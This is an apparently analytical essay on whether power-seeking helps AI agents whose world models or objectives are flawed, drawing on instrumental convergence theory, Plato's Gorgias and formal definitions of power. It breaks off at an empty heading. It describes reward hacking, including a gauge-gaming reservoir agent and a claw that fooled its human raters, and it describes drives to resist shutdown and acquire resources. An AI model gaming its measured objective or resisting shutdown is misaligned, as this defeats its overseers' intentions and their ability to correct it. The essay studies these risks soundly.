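# Does Power Help an AI Agent Achieve Its Objectives When Its Values or World Model Are Flawed?

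## Agents, objectives and world models

An artificial agent is an AI system that pursues goals in the outside world, guided by its beliefs about that world. Developers now build such agents from large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. A user states an objective in ordinary words, the model drafts a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model. Tarsney (2025) calls this arrangement a language agent in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

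Much of the concern about very capable agents rests on the argument that money, computers, access and influence will probably help an agent achieve its objective, whatever it is, so a capable agent will probably try to acquire them. This argument is easiest to accept for an agent that knows what its actions will lead to and has the right objective, but real agents may fall short on both. An agent with a false world model can use its power to carry out a plan that defeats its own objective. If the objective itself was badly chosen, the agent can achieve it completely without giving its makers anything they wanted.

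### The parts of an agent

Dividing an agent into four parts helps predict what it will do. Its *objective*, or final goal, is what it pursues as an end in itself. Its *world model* is its representation of how things are and what its actions would cause. *Planning* is the search through possible actions for one whose predicted result scores well on the objective. Its *available means* are the actions it can take, such as throwing a switch, logging into an account or talking to someone.

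People often explain someone's behavior by separating their objectives from their world model and capabilities. A woman who meant to fly to New York but is still at home at noon may not have cared much about going, may have thought the flight left in the evening, may not have worked out how long packing would take, or may have found no taxi. Carlsmith (2021) relies on this common-sense division in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* His term "agentic planning" covers any system that uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out.

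An agent can be intelligent without having the means to act on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls these means affordances and gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no way to act. An AI system inside a sealed computer environment has a few affordances, since it can at least talk to its operators. An internet connection gives it many more.

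Some AI systems have separate components for their world model and their objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of PlaNet, a 2018 agent with three learned models. The first estimates the current state of the environment from past observations and actions. The second, the transition model, predicts which state will follow a given action. The third, the reward model, predicts how much reward a state brings. At every step, PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, uses the transition model to predict the results of each, adds up the expected reward along the way, and refines its plan accordingly. The first two models make up its world model. The reward model serves as its objective, at least if it has learned to represent outcomes in the environment robustly.

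Other systems consist of a single network without such separate parts, and Ngo and colleagues treat it as an open question how far those networks plan internally. Carlsmith requires only that a system do something close enough to planning that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. It doesn't need an explicit objective written down somewhere inside. MuZero, which learns a model of a board game and uses it to plan its moves, meets this standard. A thermostat does not, and neither does a text generator that writes a business plan without using it to promote any objective of its own. This report uses "wants" and "believes" in this modest sense when describing AI agents.

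### How a choice comes out of the parts

The standard account of how an agent should combine what it wants with what it believes is expected utility theory. A *utility* is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act $A$ is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that act:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

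According to the theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

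Now change one part at a time. Suppose the walker thinks that the probability of rain is only 0.3. Leaving the umbrella comes to 7, and the walker leaves it, with exactly the same tastes as before. Or keep the probability at 0.6 and change the utilities, as the encyclopedia does, to 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free. Taking the umbrella comes to 4 and leaving it to 4.4, so again the walker leaves it. The second set of utilities ranks the three outcomes in the same order as the first. An objective can therefore steer an agent to a different act even when it puts every outcome in the right order, simply because the distances between them are off. (And a walker who owns no umbrella gets wet or doesn't, whatever the sums come to.)

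Suppose the walker has the original tastes but believes the chance of rain is 0.3 when it is really 0.6. The walker expects leaving the umbrella to be worth 7 and chooses on that basis, but gets 4 on average.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists three components of expected utility theory: a utility function, a probability function, and a norm for combining them. These correspond fairly well to an agent's objective, world model and planning. The theory has serious rivals, and the entry describes difficult cases for it, including infinite value, goods that can't be compared, and aversion to risk. Carlsmith tries not to rely on the theory. Tarsney assumes it and acknowledges that the assumption is substantive, but notes that it doesn't restrict what an agent's final goals can be.

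### The reservoir

Suppose an AI agent controls the gates that route water around a small town, and the town wants its reservoir as full as possible by August. In spring the reservoir holds 60 of a possible 100 units, and another 40 units of meltwater will flow down from the hills to a fork. An old canal runs from the fork to the reservoir, but it leaks, so only 30 of the 40 units would arrive. A stream also leaves the fork. It heads towards the reservoir, but then bends behind a ridge and joins the river below the dam, so none of its water reaches the reservoir.

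The first example, the *stream agent*, has the right objective but a wrong world model. It believes that the stream feeds the reservoir and would deliver 38 of the 40 units. As long as somebody else controls the gate at the fork and keeps it turned to the canal, this mistake doesn't affect the outcome, and the reservoir stands at 90 in August. If the agent controls the gate, it predicts 98 by stream and 90 by canal. It plans correctly from these predictions and picks the stream, but the reservoir ends up at 60.

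Suppose the extra gate were instead on a pipe from a hill lake with 10 units to spare, and the agent's map were correct about the pipe. The agent, still without the fork, would then bring the reservoir to 100. So control of more gates can help the stream agent or leave it much worse off in August, depending on whether the new gate lets it act on its false belief. The outcome also depends on whether the agent learns. An agent that watched the water level and revised its map might lose only a day's meltwater.

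The *gauge agent* has a correct map but the wrong objective, which is to maximise the reading on the reservoir's gauge. As long as its gates only move water into and out of the reservoir, the reading and the water rise together, and nobody could tell this agent from a well-designed one. It can even be trusted with the fork gate, because it knows where the stream goes. But the gauge stands in a small side basin with its own gate. If the agent controls that gate, it can fill the basin, shut it off from the reservoir and hold the reading at 100. It then has no reason to send any meltwater down the canal. The extra control gives the agent more of what its objective counts, 100 instead of 90, but may leave the town with 60. Whether that is a success depends on whether one judges it by the agent's objective or by the town's water supply.

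*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, describes a well-known thought experiment about this kind of failure. A chess robot has an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is to make that count as large as possible, it can simply increment the register without playing chess. Omohundro's remedy is to define utility in terms of what should happen in the world. Ngo and colleagues recount a real experiment in which human feedback was supposed to teach a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system instead learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the human supervisors rewarded it. The fact that the system collected the reward doesn't settle whether it had anything like an objective of its own.

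Fixing one of these faults can make the other worse. Ngo and colleagues make this point about planners with PlaNet's general design. A better transition model would probably make such a planner less clumsy in unfamiliar conditions, but if its reward model is systematically biased, the improvement could do harm, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A more accurate map solves the stream agent's problem, but the gauge agent may use one to find out what the basin gate can do.

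### Means, ends and two theses

The stream agent wants to control the fork gate only because it expects the gate to bring in water. A full reservoir is its *final goal*, and control of the gate is an *instrumental goal*, something it pursues for the sake of something else. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a reference entry on a discussion forum, illustrates the difference with air travel. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere and expected the ticket to get them there, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Instrumental goals depend on the world model as well as the final goal, so a false belief can produce an instrumental goal that doesn't help achieve the final goal.

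Two theses about goals, both proposed within a few years of each other, dominate the discussion of power-seeking AI. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His talk illustrates the reasoning with a chess robot. Better algorithms would improve the robot's play for the whole of its future, so it has a reason to improve itself. A change to its goals would do damage for just as long, so it has a reason to make those goals explicit and protect them. It can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, including chess, so it has a reason to acquire them.

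Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the ideas the form that most later writers use. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which covers the world model and planning in the four-part picture but not the objective. For example, a highly intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be unintelligent may not remain intelligent for long. The thesis also doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a machine any goal one likes.

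Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses survival, preserving one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He suggests that even an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources, if it gave up nothing to get them, so that it could repeatedly check that it had made 32.

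The instrumental convergence thesis claims that certain things, such as resources, would help agents achieve their goals, and predicts that agents will therefore seek them. This prediction depends on agents noticing that these things would help. Bostrom acknowledges this and expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to notice. He also presents the thesis as a tendency. The GreaterWrong entry likewise describes convergence as a default, allowing for unusual goals that resources would not serve. Philosophers have since disputed whether power is one of these generally useful things.

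Tarsney observes that the word "power" has little explicit role in either Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's. Later authors used it to group survival, resources, information and similar goals. In its plainest sense, which can be called *instrumental power*, it is an agent's capacity to carry out the means it chooses, through resources, access, influence or skill. Some stricter definitions also make success part of what "power" means.

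### Three separate questions

Whether an agent seeks power, whether it achieves its goals and whether it harms others are separate questions that are easy to confuse. In laying out the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI, Tarsney distinguishes several routes that people might have in mind. A superhuman agent might gain power and thereby take it away from humanity. It might use its power to achieve final goals that are terrible for people. Or the steps it takes to gain power might themselves be catastrophic. Only the second route requires the agent to achieve its final goals, and the third does not obviously require it to succeed at anything.

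Technology can also cause harm without seeking power, as when planes crash or reactors melt down. Carlsmith grants that AI systems that never try to gain or keep power could do a lot of damage, but he thinks that the limits of the power they already have would more easily contain it, and that they would not fight to keep that power when people tried to stop them.

In the reservoir example, seeking power, achieving an objective and causing harm don't always go together. A stream agent that lobbies the council for the fork gate seeks power, and if it gets the gate, it fails at its own objective and leaves the town short of water. If the town has a second supply, the same agent seeks power and fails but harms nobody. The gauge agent that asks for the basin gate achieves its objective at the town's expense. An agent that has a perfect map and the right objective, and doesn't seek more gates,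 may fill the reservoir on schedule but flood a farm in the process.

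## Doing what one chooses and getting what one wants

The stream agent controls the fork gate and does exactly what it chooses, yet it doesn't get a full reservoir. Plato's *Gorgias* (1925, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation) addressed this gap about 2,400 years ago. In it, Socrates and Polus, a follower of the rhetoric teacher Gorgias, disagree about whether orators are powerful. Polus thinks they plainly are because, like despots, they can kill, banish or rob anyone they think fit. Socrates replies that orators and despots have the least power of anyone in their cities, because they do whatever they think best but almost nothing that they want.

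### The argument in steps

Socrates begins with people who take medicine on a doctor's orders. They want to be healthy, not to swallow the medicine and suffer the pain. Similarly, people who trade by sea want wealth, not the danger and trouble of the voyage. Polus accepts both examples. He also agrees that wisdom, health and wealth are good and their opposites bad, while walking, running, sailing, sticks and stones are neither good nor bad in themselves. People do neutral things, such as walking or sailing, for the sake of good ones.

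Socrates then treats killing, banishing and confiscating in the same way. A ruler puts a man to death because he thinks he will be better off for it. If the killing in fact leaves him worse off, he has done what he thought fit, but Polus reluctantly admits that he has not done what he wanted. The argument comes to this:

1. Power is good for whoever has it.
2. People who do one thing for the sake of another want the end and not the means.
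3. An act that defeats its end is therefore not something the person wanted to do.
4. So someone can do whatever he thinks fit in a city without having great power.

This conclusion is more modest than Socrates' opening claim, since it shows only that a despot might fail to do what he wants. Barney points out in *Plato on the Desire for the Good* (2010) that it is carefully conditional. To show that unjust despots do fail, Socrates also needs the claim that injustice is the worst thing that can befall the person who commits it, which he argues for only later in the dialogue.

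### Is success part of what "power" means?

Much depends on the premise that power is good for its holder. In *Socrates and Coherent Desire* (2024), Brown and Shaw show that Polus accepts this premise but has other beliefs that contradict it. He believes that power is the ability to do what one wants, and that doing what one wants is the same as doing what one thinks best. Together these beliefs imply that power is the ability to do what one thinks best. But he also admits that doing what one thinks best is bad for a person who lacks intelligence, so power would be bad for unintelligent people. Socrates resolves the contradiction by denying that doing what one wants is the same as doing what one thinks best.

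Polus had another way out: he could have given up the claim that power is good to have. Several commentators have complained that Socrates exploits that claim. Wolfsdorf (2008), in *Gorgias 466a4–468e5*, reports Roslyn Weiss's objection that being powerful ordinarily means only being able to do whatever one pleases. Socrates himself seems to see the difficulty in another dialogue, *Hippias Major*, where he considers defining fineness as power but drops the idea because power isn't always fine.

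Wolfsdorf nevertheless defends Socrates. Socrates asks whether Polus means by "power" something good for its possessor, and Polus says that of course he does, so Socrates isn't himself asserting that all power is good. English has a similar usage, as when we praise someone by saying she has a powerful mind. Campbell (2017), in *Power, Getting What You Want, and Happiness*, likewise argues that Socrates' reasoning is valid and that he uses "power" and "want" only in Polus's own conventional sense.

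So the argument does build success into "power", but with Polus's agreement. That makes it a fair argument against Polus and a poor one against anybody who means only instrumental power. A despot whose guards obey him has a great deal of that, whether or not their obedience does him any good. (Modern definitions of power divide over the same point.)

Polus's premise that power benefits its holder is ambiguous. If power always benefits its holder, one disastrous execution proves that a despot had none, and hardly anyone in history has had any. If power only tends to benefit its holder, one disaster proves very little. Brown and Shaw find a more reasonable version in the text, in which Polus admires oratory because he thinks it enables people to live well. Socrates then only has to show that acting freely but unintelligently won't do that. They also think Socrates recognises two kinds of power: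 the ability to do what seems best, which can harm its owner, and the ability to do what one really wants, which is always good.

Later, Socrates gives an example that doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken. Suppose he hid a dagger under his arm in a crowded market and told Polus that he had just acquired a despot's power, since he could kill anyone there the moment he saw fit. By that standard, he says, everybody has great power, because anyone could set fire to a house, or to the Athenian arsenals and warships. Polus agrees that this isn't great power, because anyone who acted this way would certainly be punished. Socrates concludes that Polus, too, thinks doing as one sees fit is power only when it brings some advantage.

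Polus probably conceded too quickly. A man with a dagger can kill one or two people before the crowd seizes him, and after that he can do nothing, whereas a despot can go on killing for years. The dagger gives the man little power even if power is simply what a person can carry out, so the example doesn't show whether benefit is part of power. It does show that a list of what someone could do now overstates his power if doing any of it would take away all his later options.

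### Did the despot want to do it?

An obvious objection to the claim that nobody wants an act that defeats its end is that people can choose such an act freely. Polus's main example of a despot is Archelaus, who murdered his way to the throne of Macedonia. Suppose he orders an execution to make himself safer, and it makes him less safe. Surely he wanted the execution, since nobody forced him and something must have moved him to order it.

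Socrates himself seems to waver on this, saying first that people don't want what they do for the sake of an end, and a few lines later that they do want it if it is beneficial. Wolfsdorf reconciles the two statements by distinguishing what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. The patient wants the medicine only in so far as it leads to health, not for its own sake. This is essentially the modern distinction between final and instrumental goals. It doesn't settle whether the patient wants the medicine if it turns out to be poison.

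Barney traces the difficulty to an ambiguous step, which she puts in terms of Archelaus: he wants to kill his enemies if it is better for him, and doesn't want to if it isn't. Archelaus could readily agree, meaning that he would lose interest in the killing if he *thought* it would do him no good. Socrates takes the statement to mean that what Archelaus wants now depends on the *actual* result, which Archelaus can't yet see. This looks like an equivocation, and Polus hesitates at this point.

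One way to make sense of it is to ask under what description a person wants something. Barney discusses two cases from earlier scholars. Oedipus wants to marry Queen Jocasta and doesn't want to marry his mother, but Jocasta is his mother, so whether he wants this marriage depends on how one describes it. A diner who wants pepper reaches for the salt by mistake, and a friend who notices may well say, "You don't really want that!" Similarly, Archelaus wants the execution because he believes it is "the execution that will make me safe", but no execution fits that description.

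Wolfsdorf notices a similar ambiguity in the phrase "doing what one wants", which can mean either taking the steps one wants to take or achieving the end one wants. Archelaus takes the steps but doesn't achieve the end. On this reading, Socrates' point is true but not very surprising, and he doesn't need to deny that Archelaus wanted to give the order.

Chafets (2021), in *The Good and Its Guises*, keeps more of the paradox. On his reading, every desire that moves people to act contains the proviso that its object is good. If the object isn't good, they haven't done what they wanted, even if they never find out. This avoids the equivocation because the proviso is part of Archelaus's own desire and Socrates doesn't impose it. But this may not be true of every desire. A patient who would spit out the medicine on learning that it was poison plausibly had such a proviso, but it is harder to attribute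 one to a man who would take his revenge even if he knew it would ruin him.

### Does Socrates mean it?

Scholars disagree about how much of this Socrates believes. According to Wolfsdorf's survey, Kevin McTighe argued in 1984 that the argument is fallacious, because one premise says that people want what seems good to them and another that they want what is good, and that it is not evidence of Plato's own theory of desire. McTighe thinks Socrates is trying to shake Polus's confidence in his own wisdom. Weiss (1992) also thinks the argument is aimed at Polus personally and that its second half is invalid, but she thinks Socrates wants to rid him of the belief that it is a good thing to be able to kill, rob and banish people.

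Terry Penner (1991) and Heda Segvic (2000) think Socrates means what he says. Penner suggests that people can want what is really best for themselves, even if it differs from what they think best, just as parents want what is really best for their children. He also counts an act's consequences as part of the act, so a man who falsely believes that an act will make him happy does not desire that act. Segvic thinks Socrates introduces a special notion of wanting that resembles perception. Perceiving an object requires having impressions that come from it in the right way, and wanting something in this sense requires recognising that it is good, not just guessing correctly.

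These readings make it hard to explain why despots act at all. Barney objects that if Archelaus's order doesn't come from a desire, then "seeing fit" does everything a desire does without being one. Brown and Shaw have a related worry about Penner's view that what a person wants depends on what is really good, regardless of what he believes. If what a person *thinks best* also depends on what is really good, then despots can't even do what they think best, which Socrates says they can. If it doesn't, Penner needs to explain why the two differ.

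Wolfsdorf takes a middle course and calls the argument dialectical, meaning that Socrates uses some premises that he doesn't hold himself but that most of his contemporaries would accept, such as the premise that health and wealth are goods like wisdom. Socrates could also reach the same conclusion without these premises, by a longer route. Wolfsdorf finds no special kind of wanting in the passage, and no ultimate good that people pursue in everything they do. On his reading, people generally act to get things like wisdom, health and wealth, and they sometimes choose the wrong means.

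Wolfsdorf's reading requires the fewest assumptions about desire of these. But if the argument concerns only mistaken means, it is hard to see why despots should do almost nothing they want, since, as Brown and Shaw observe, even moderately clever people often get the health and wealth they want.

### Polus's challenge

Polus doesn't believe that Socrates would turn down a despot's freedom. He asks whether Socrates would envy a man who could execute or imprison anyone he thought fit. Socrates says he wouldn't, because a man who kills unjustly deserves pity and even one who kills justly is not enviable. Polus responds with the story of Archelaus, a slave's son with no claim to the throne, who got his uncle and cousin drunk and murdered them. Archelaus then threw the rightful heir, a boy of about seven, down a well and told the boy's mother that her son had fallen in while chasing a goose.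 Polus remarks sarcastically that this must make Archelaus the most wretched man in Macedonia.

Archelaus is a hard case for the argument about means. He wanted the throne, got it by murder, and kept it from 413 BC until his death in 399. Nothing in Polus's story suggests that Archelaus misjudged what his acts would lead to. If he deserves pity, it must be because the throne wasn't worth committing murder for, and the examples of the medicine and the voyage can't show that.

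Polus could also say that freedom can't hurt a man who needn't use it, since Socrates could take a despot's office and execute nobody. But this is reassuring only if the person in office can tell which options to leave alone. Anyone who envies a despot is presumably imagining having both the office and good judgement. The office is much less enviable without good judgement, even to someone who doesn't object to injustice.

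Brown and Shaw give a reason why a badly guided person might do worse with great freedom than with a little. Most people avoid serious injustice, if only because they fear punishment. Orators and despots can escape punishment, so they act on unexamined desires that other people restrain. On Brown and Shaw's reading, Socrates thinks the despots fail by their own standards, because he believes that everyone, on reflection, wants to act justly.

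### Knowing what the good is and knowing what produces it

Shortly before the argument about power, Socrates complains that rhetoric isn't a craft, because orators can't explain what they provide or what causes it. Wolfsdorf uses this complaint to distinguish *identity knowledge*, which is knowing what something is, from *causal knowledge*, which is knowing how to produce it. In medicine, these are knowing what bodily health is and knowing how to bring it about. Orators lack both kinds of knowledge about the good, since they mistake pleasure for it and don't know how to produce it.

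Wolfsdorf reads the argument about medicine and voyages as one about causal knowledge, though he admits that it makes this point only indirectly. On his reading, Socrates accepts health and wealth as good here, although he ranks them below wisdom elsewhere, so that only the choice of means is in question. Socrates turns to what the good is in his next argument with Polus, about whether doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Brown and Shaw think Socrates is already concerned with ends in the first argument. On their reading, wealth is good only when wisdom guides its use, so a merchant who comes home rich may still not have what he wants.

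Whichever reading is right, the distinction helps separate a false world model from flawed values. A doctor who knows what health is but prescribes the wrong drug lacks causal knowledge, as does the stream agent. A doctor who thinks health is plumpness lacks identity knowledge, and may be very good at making patients plump. The gauge agent resembles this second doctor because it is very good at producing the wrong thing.

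The resemblance is only partial. The doctor is trying to make people healthy, so a plump patient who is dying would give her a reason to change her mind about what health is. An empty reservoir would give the gauge agent no such reason, because it isn't trying to fill the reservoir.

Plato can treat bad values as a kind of ignorance because he thinks everyone already seeks the real good. On Barney's fairly mild interpretation, people who pursue what seems good to them are trying to get what really is good, and can fail. She cites Socrates' observation in the *Republic* that many people are content with what merely passes for just, but nobody is content with what merely passes for good. This is plausible for people, but it doesn't prove that every possible agent has the same aim.

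Thomas Hobbes, whom Barney contrasts with Plato, held that "good" is just the name people give to whatever they desire. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows for a highly intelligent agent whose goal is to count grains of sand, is also hard to reconcile with Plato's view.

The point about mistaken means holds even if Hobbes and Bostrom are right. It requires only that an agent acts for an end, whether or not that end is worth having, and can be wrong about what its act will cause. A despot who banishes a general to protect himself, but gives his enemies a commander by doing so, has done what he chose but not got what he wanted. A sand-counting agent that accidentally washes its beach into the sea has failed in the same way.

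We need a standard to say that an agent is mistaken about its *ends*. For Socrates, as Brown and Shaw read him, the standard is what the agent itself would want if it thought its desires through and made them coherent. He attributes such wants to people based on desires they already have, much as someone might respond to a friend's outburst with "You do not really think that!" By this standard, a despot who also cares about acting justly can be mistaken about his ends.

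Brown and Shaw's Socrates expects everyone to have that concern because everyone he has examined has had it, and Brown and Shaw accept that further cases could undermine his confidence. An agent whose desires were already consistent and were only about the gauge would be such a case. Anyone who calls its objective mistaken must be judging it by some other standard, such as its designers' intentions, the town's need for water, or morality, and has to say which.

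## What "power" means and when it implies success

Writers on AI define power more exactly than Polus did, but they still disagree about whether it includes success. Some definitions cover only what an agent could do if it chose to, while others require that the agent be good at getting what it wants.

A locked safe is a good test for any definition of power. Suppose a robot wants the gold inside a safe with a six-digit keypad. Only one of the million possible codes opens the door, and a single wrong entry jams the lock for good. The code is 407192, and the robot is able to enter it right now, but it doesn't know that this is the code. If it realises that it doesn't know the code, it may look for the owner, but if it wrongly feels sure that the code is 123456, it will enter that and lose the gold.

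### Control, robustness and usefulness

Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue in *Robustness and Resource Control* that the case for power-seeking AI depends on which of several meanings of "power" is used. People mostly fear *resource control power*, the ability to allocate, withhold and generally control resources that matter to humanity. These resources include oxygen, money, lithium, and other people's decisions and movements. By this standard, the President of the United States is the most powerful person in the world. Control of one of Jupiter's moons doesn't count, even though it might help with some goals.

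Controlling resources doesn't imply getting what one wants. Being president would hinder someone who wants to play professional baseball or stay out of the newspapers. Defining power as control over resources also leaves out what the holder knows. A robot with a safe full of gold bolted to its floor can keep the gold from everyone else, but can't spend it if it doesn't know the combination.

An agent has *goal robust power* when it is well placed to achieve its own goals in varying circumstances. If two people take the bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi should the bus break down, that person has more of this power. Similarly, a chess player who holds the centre will find it easier to win whatever the opponent does next. In the limit, Levinstein and Rushing write, an agent with this kind of power gets what it wants whatever happens.

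So success is part of goal robust power by definition, but that makes it hard to say who has this power. Levinstein and Rushing accept that goal robust power depends on the agent's goal and its other capabilities. Money doesn't do much for someone who wants to be a Catholic monk, and a car gets a commuter to work on time only if she can drive. Access to the keypad adds almost nothing to the robot's goal robust power until it learns the code. A traveller who has plenty of taxi money but thinks her flight is on a different day isn't robustly placed to catch it. We therefore can't tell how much goal robust power an agent has by listing its money and access.

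An agent has *goal agnostic power* if it is likely to get what it wants, according to the probabilities of an observer who doesn't know what that is. Survival ranks high because it serves nearly every goal, money ranks somewhat lower, and the presidency lower still. This kind of power implies success only to the extent that the observer is right. Someone who wrongly assumes that the robot knows the code will credit it with power over the gold and expect it to succeed. Levinstein and Rushing allow for this, since they say that the assessment depends partly on which means the observer thinks the agent will *expect* to work.

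### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn usefulness for many goals into a number. They model the environment as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state for each action. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number whenever it is there. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step later count $\gamma$ times as much. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted total that any policy can expect to collect starting from state $s$. POWER, which they write in capitals, averages this over a distribution $\mathcal D$ of reward functions:

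$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward the agent gets for its starting state. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into a weighted average reward per step, which stays finite even when the agent looks far ahead.

Turner and colleagues calculate the value for three states, which are easier to picture as rooms. Each room has an independent random reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

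- *Dead end.* The robot can only stay where it is, so it collects one room's reward for ever. On average that is 1/2.
- *Free pair.* The robot can stay in its room or move next door and stay there. It picks the better room, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3.
- *Restless pair.* The robot can stay in its room, worth $a$, or step next door, worth $b$, but it must then come straight back. If $b$ is larger, it goes back and forth and collects $b, a, b, a$ and so on, a weighted average of $(b+\gamma a)/(1+\gamma)$. If $a$ is larger, it stays and collects $a$. Both cases equal $(\max(a,b)+\gamma a)/(1+\gamma)$, so POWER is $(2/3+\gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.59 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

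The ranking is intuitive, but a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent will get what it wants, even if it plans perfectly, because the score is an average across goals and the result for a particular goal can be bad. A robot whose only reward lies in the dead end does as well as possible there and gets nothing in the free pair. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of goals, and that a distribution concentrated on goals that reward the dead end gives the dead end the highest score.

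The formula also uses the *best* policy for each reward function, even if the agent wouldn't find it. One of the robot's possible policies is to enter 407192. That policy is optimal for any reward function that assigns a high enough reward to the gold, so POWER is calculated as if the safe were open.

### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney compares what two positions make possible, without using averages. He represents an agent's situation as a tree that branches at the agent's choices and at chance events, with an outcome at the end of every path. Each strategy yields a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. "Wider" can mean several things, and for each meaning Tarsney asks how an agent that maximises expected utility would choose between two positions if its utility function were drawn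 at random. The distribution it is drawn from treats all outcomes alike, excludes no pattern of preferences in advance, and gives complete indifference zero probability.

| One position gives more power by | if | An agent with random goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery that the other does, and more | is more likely than not to choose it |
| Interiority | all the other's lotteries lie strictly inside its range | almost certainly chooses it |
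| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | is more likely than not to choose it |

The proof for inclusion is that extra lotteries can't lower the best available expected utility, and for some utility functions they raise it. For interiority, the other position's lotteries all lie strictly inside the range, so an agent can take the best of them and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Any agent that isn't indifferent to everything therefore gains.

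For an agent that chooses correctly, more power by inclusion never gives it a worse prospect, and more power by interiority always gives it a better one. This isn't true of the permuted versions. Tarsney introduces them because inclusion and interiority rarely apply, since almost every real choice closes off something. Relabelling outcomes reflects the idea that an agent's power shouldn't depend on *which* outcomes it can bring about.

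In his own counterexample, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. Going down leads to a choice between two lotteries. The chances of A, B and C are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 in one, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in the other. Swapping the labels A and B turns the lottery above into the first of the two below, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers A to B gets less of what it wants by going down, even if it has made no mistake.

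Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with random goals. In an example with four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome can get an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome can get 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. The general idea of power can't determine which position is more useful, because that depends on what the agent is like.

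The strongest form of power is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Suppose one of them loves mushrooms but wrongly believes that suggesting them will start an argument, so she asks for ham and gets it. Her false belief keeps her from getting the pizza she wants, even though she has absolute power.

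### Is it trivial that power is useful?

One could avoid cases like this by defining power as the ability to get what one wants. J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this definition in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft posted on GreaterWrong. He argues that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, the claim that power is useful is true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Birthday candles and a talent for dancing the Macarena are also useful if having them requires no sacrifice, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will collect candles. Under this definition, someone who doesn't know an agent's ends also can't tell what power would look like for it.

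Gallow doesn't think counting options solves the problem. The claim that more options are useful isn't trivial, but it may be false. A longer menu takes longer to consider, people reasonably like a curated list, and having more options than one's neighbours can cause resentment.

Tarsney quotes the central passage of the candles objection and replies that Gallow's definition refers to the ends a particular agent happens to have, while inclusion and interiority don't mention any agent's ends. He grants that his first two results are elementary, but he thinks they matter for two reasons. First, they imply that agents may give something up or take risks to gain power. If one position is better by interiority, any agent that isn't wholly indifferent will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to reach it. Second, familiar goals such as survival count as power in his sense. A destroyed agent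 is left with a single lottery, which it could probably have had anyway by surviving and doing nothing, so survival gives more power than destruction.

This is a good reply to the charge of triviality, because it isn't true by definition that survival, information or money widens the range of lotteries an agent can choose from. Tarsney admits that he needs some idealisation to show that they do, especially for money. He doesn't deal with the drawbacks of having many options, because the agents in his model deliberate instantly and without using any resources.

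Gallow's objection matters for mistaken agents too. If the definition of power includes success, power always helps, but an outsider can't tell whether money or access to a keypad gives a particular agent any power. If power means having a range of options, an outsider can recognise it, but it may not help the agent succeed.

### Being able to and knowing how

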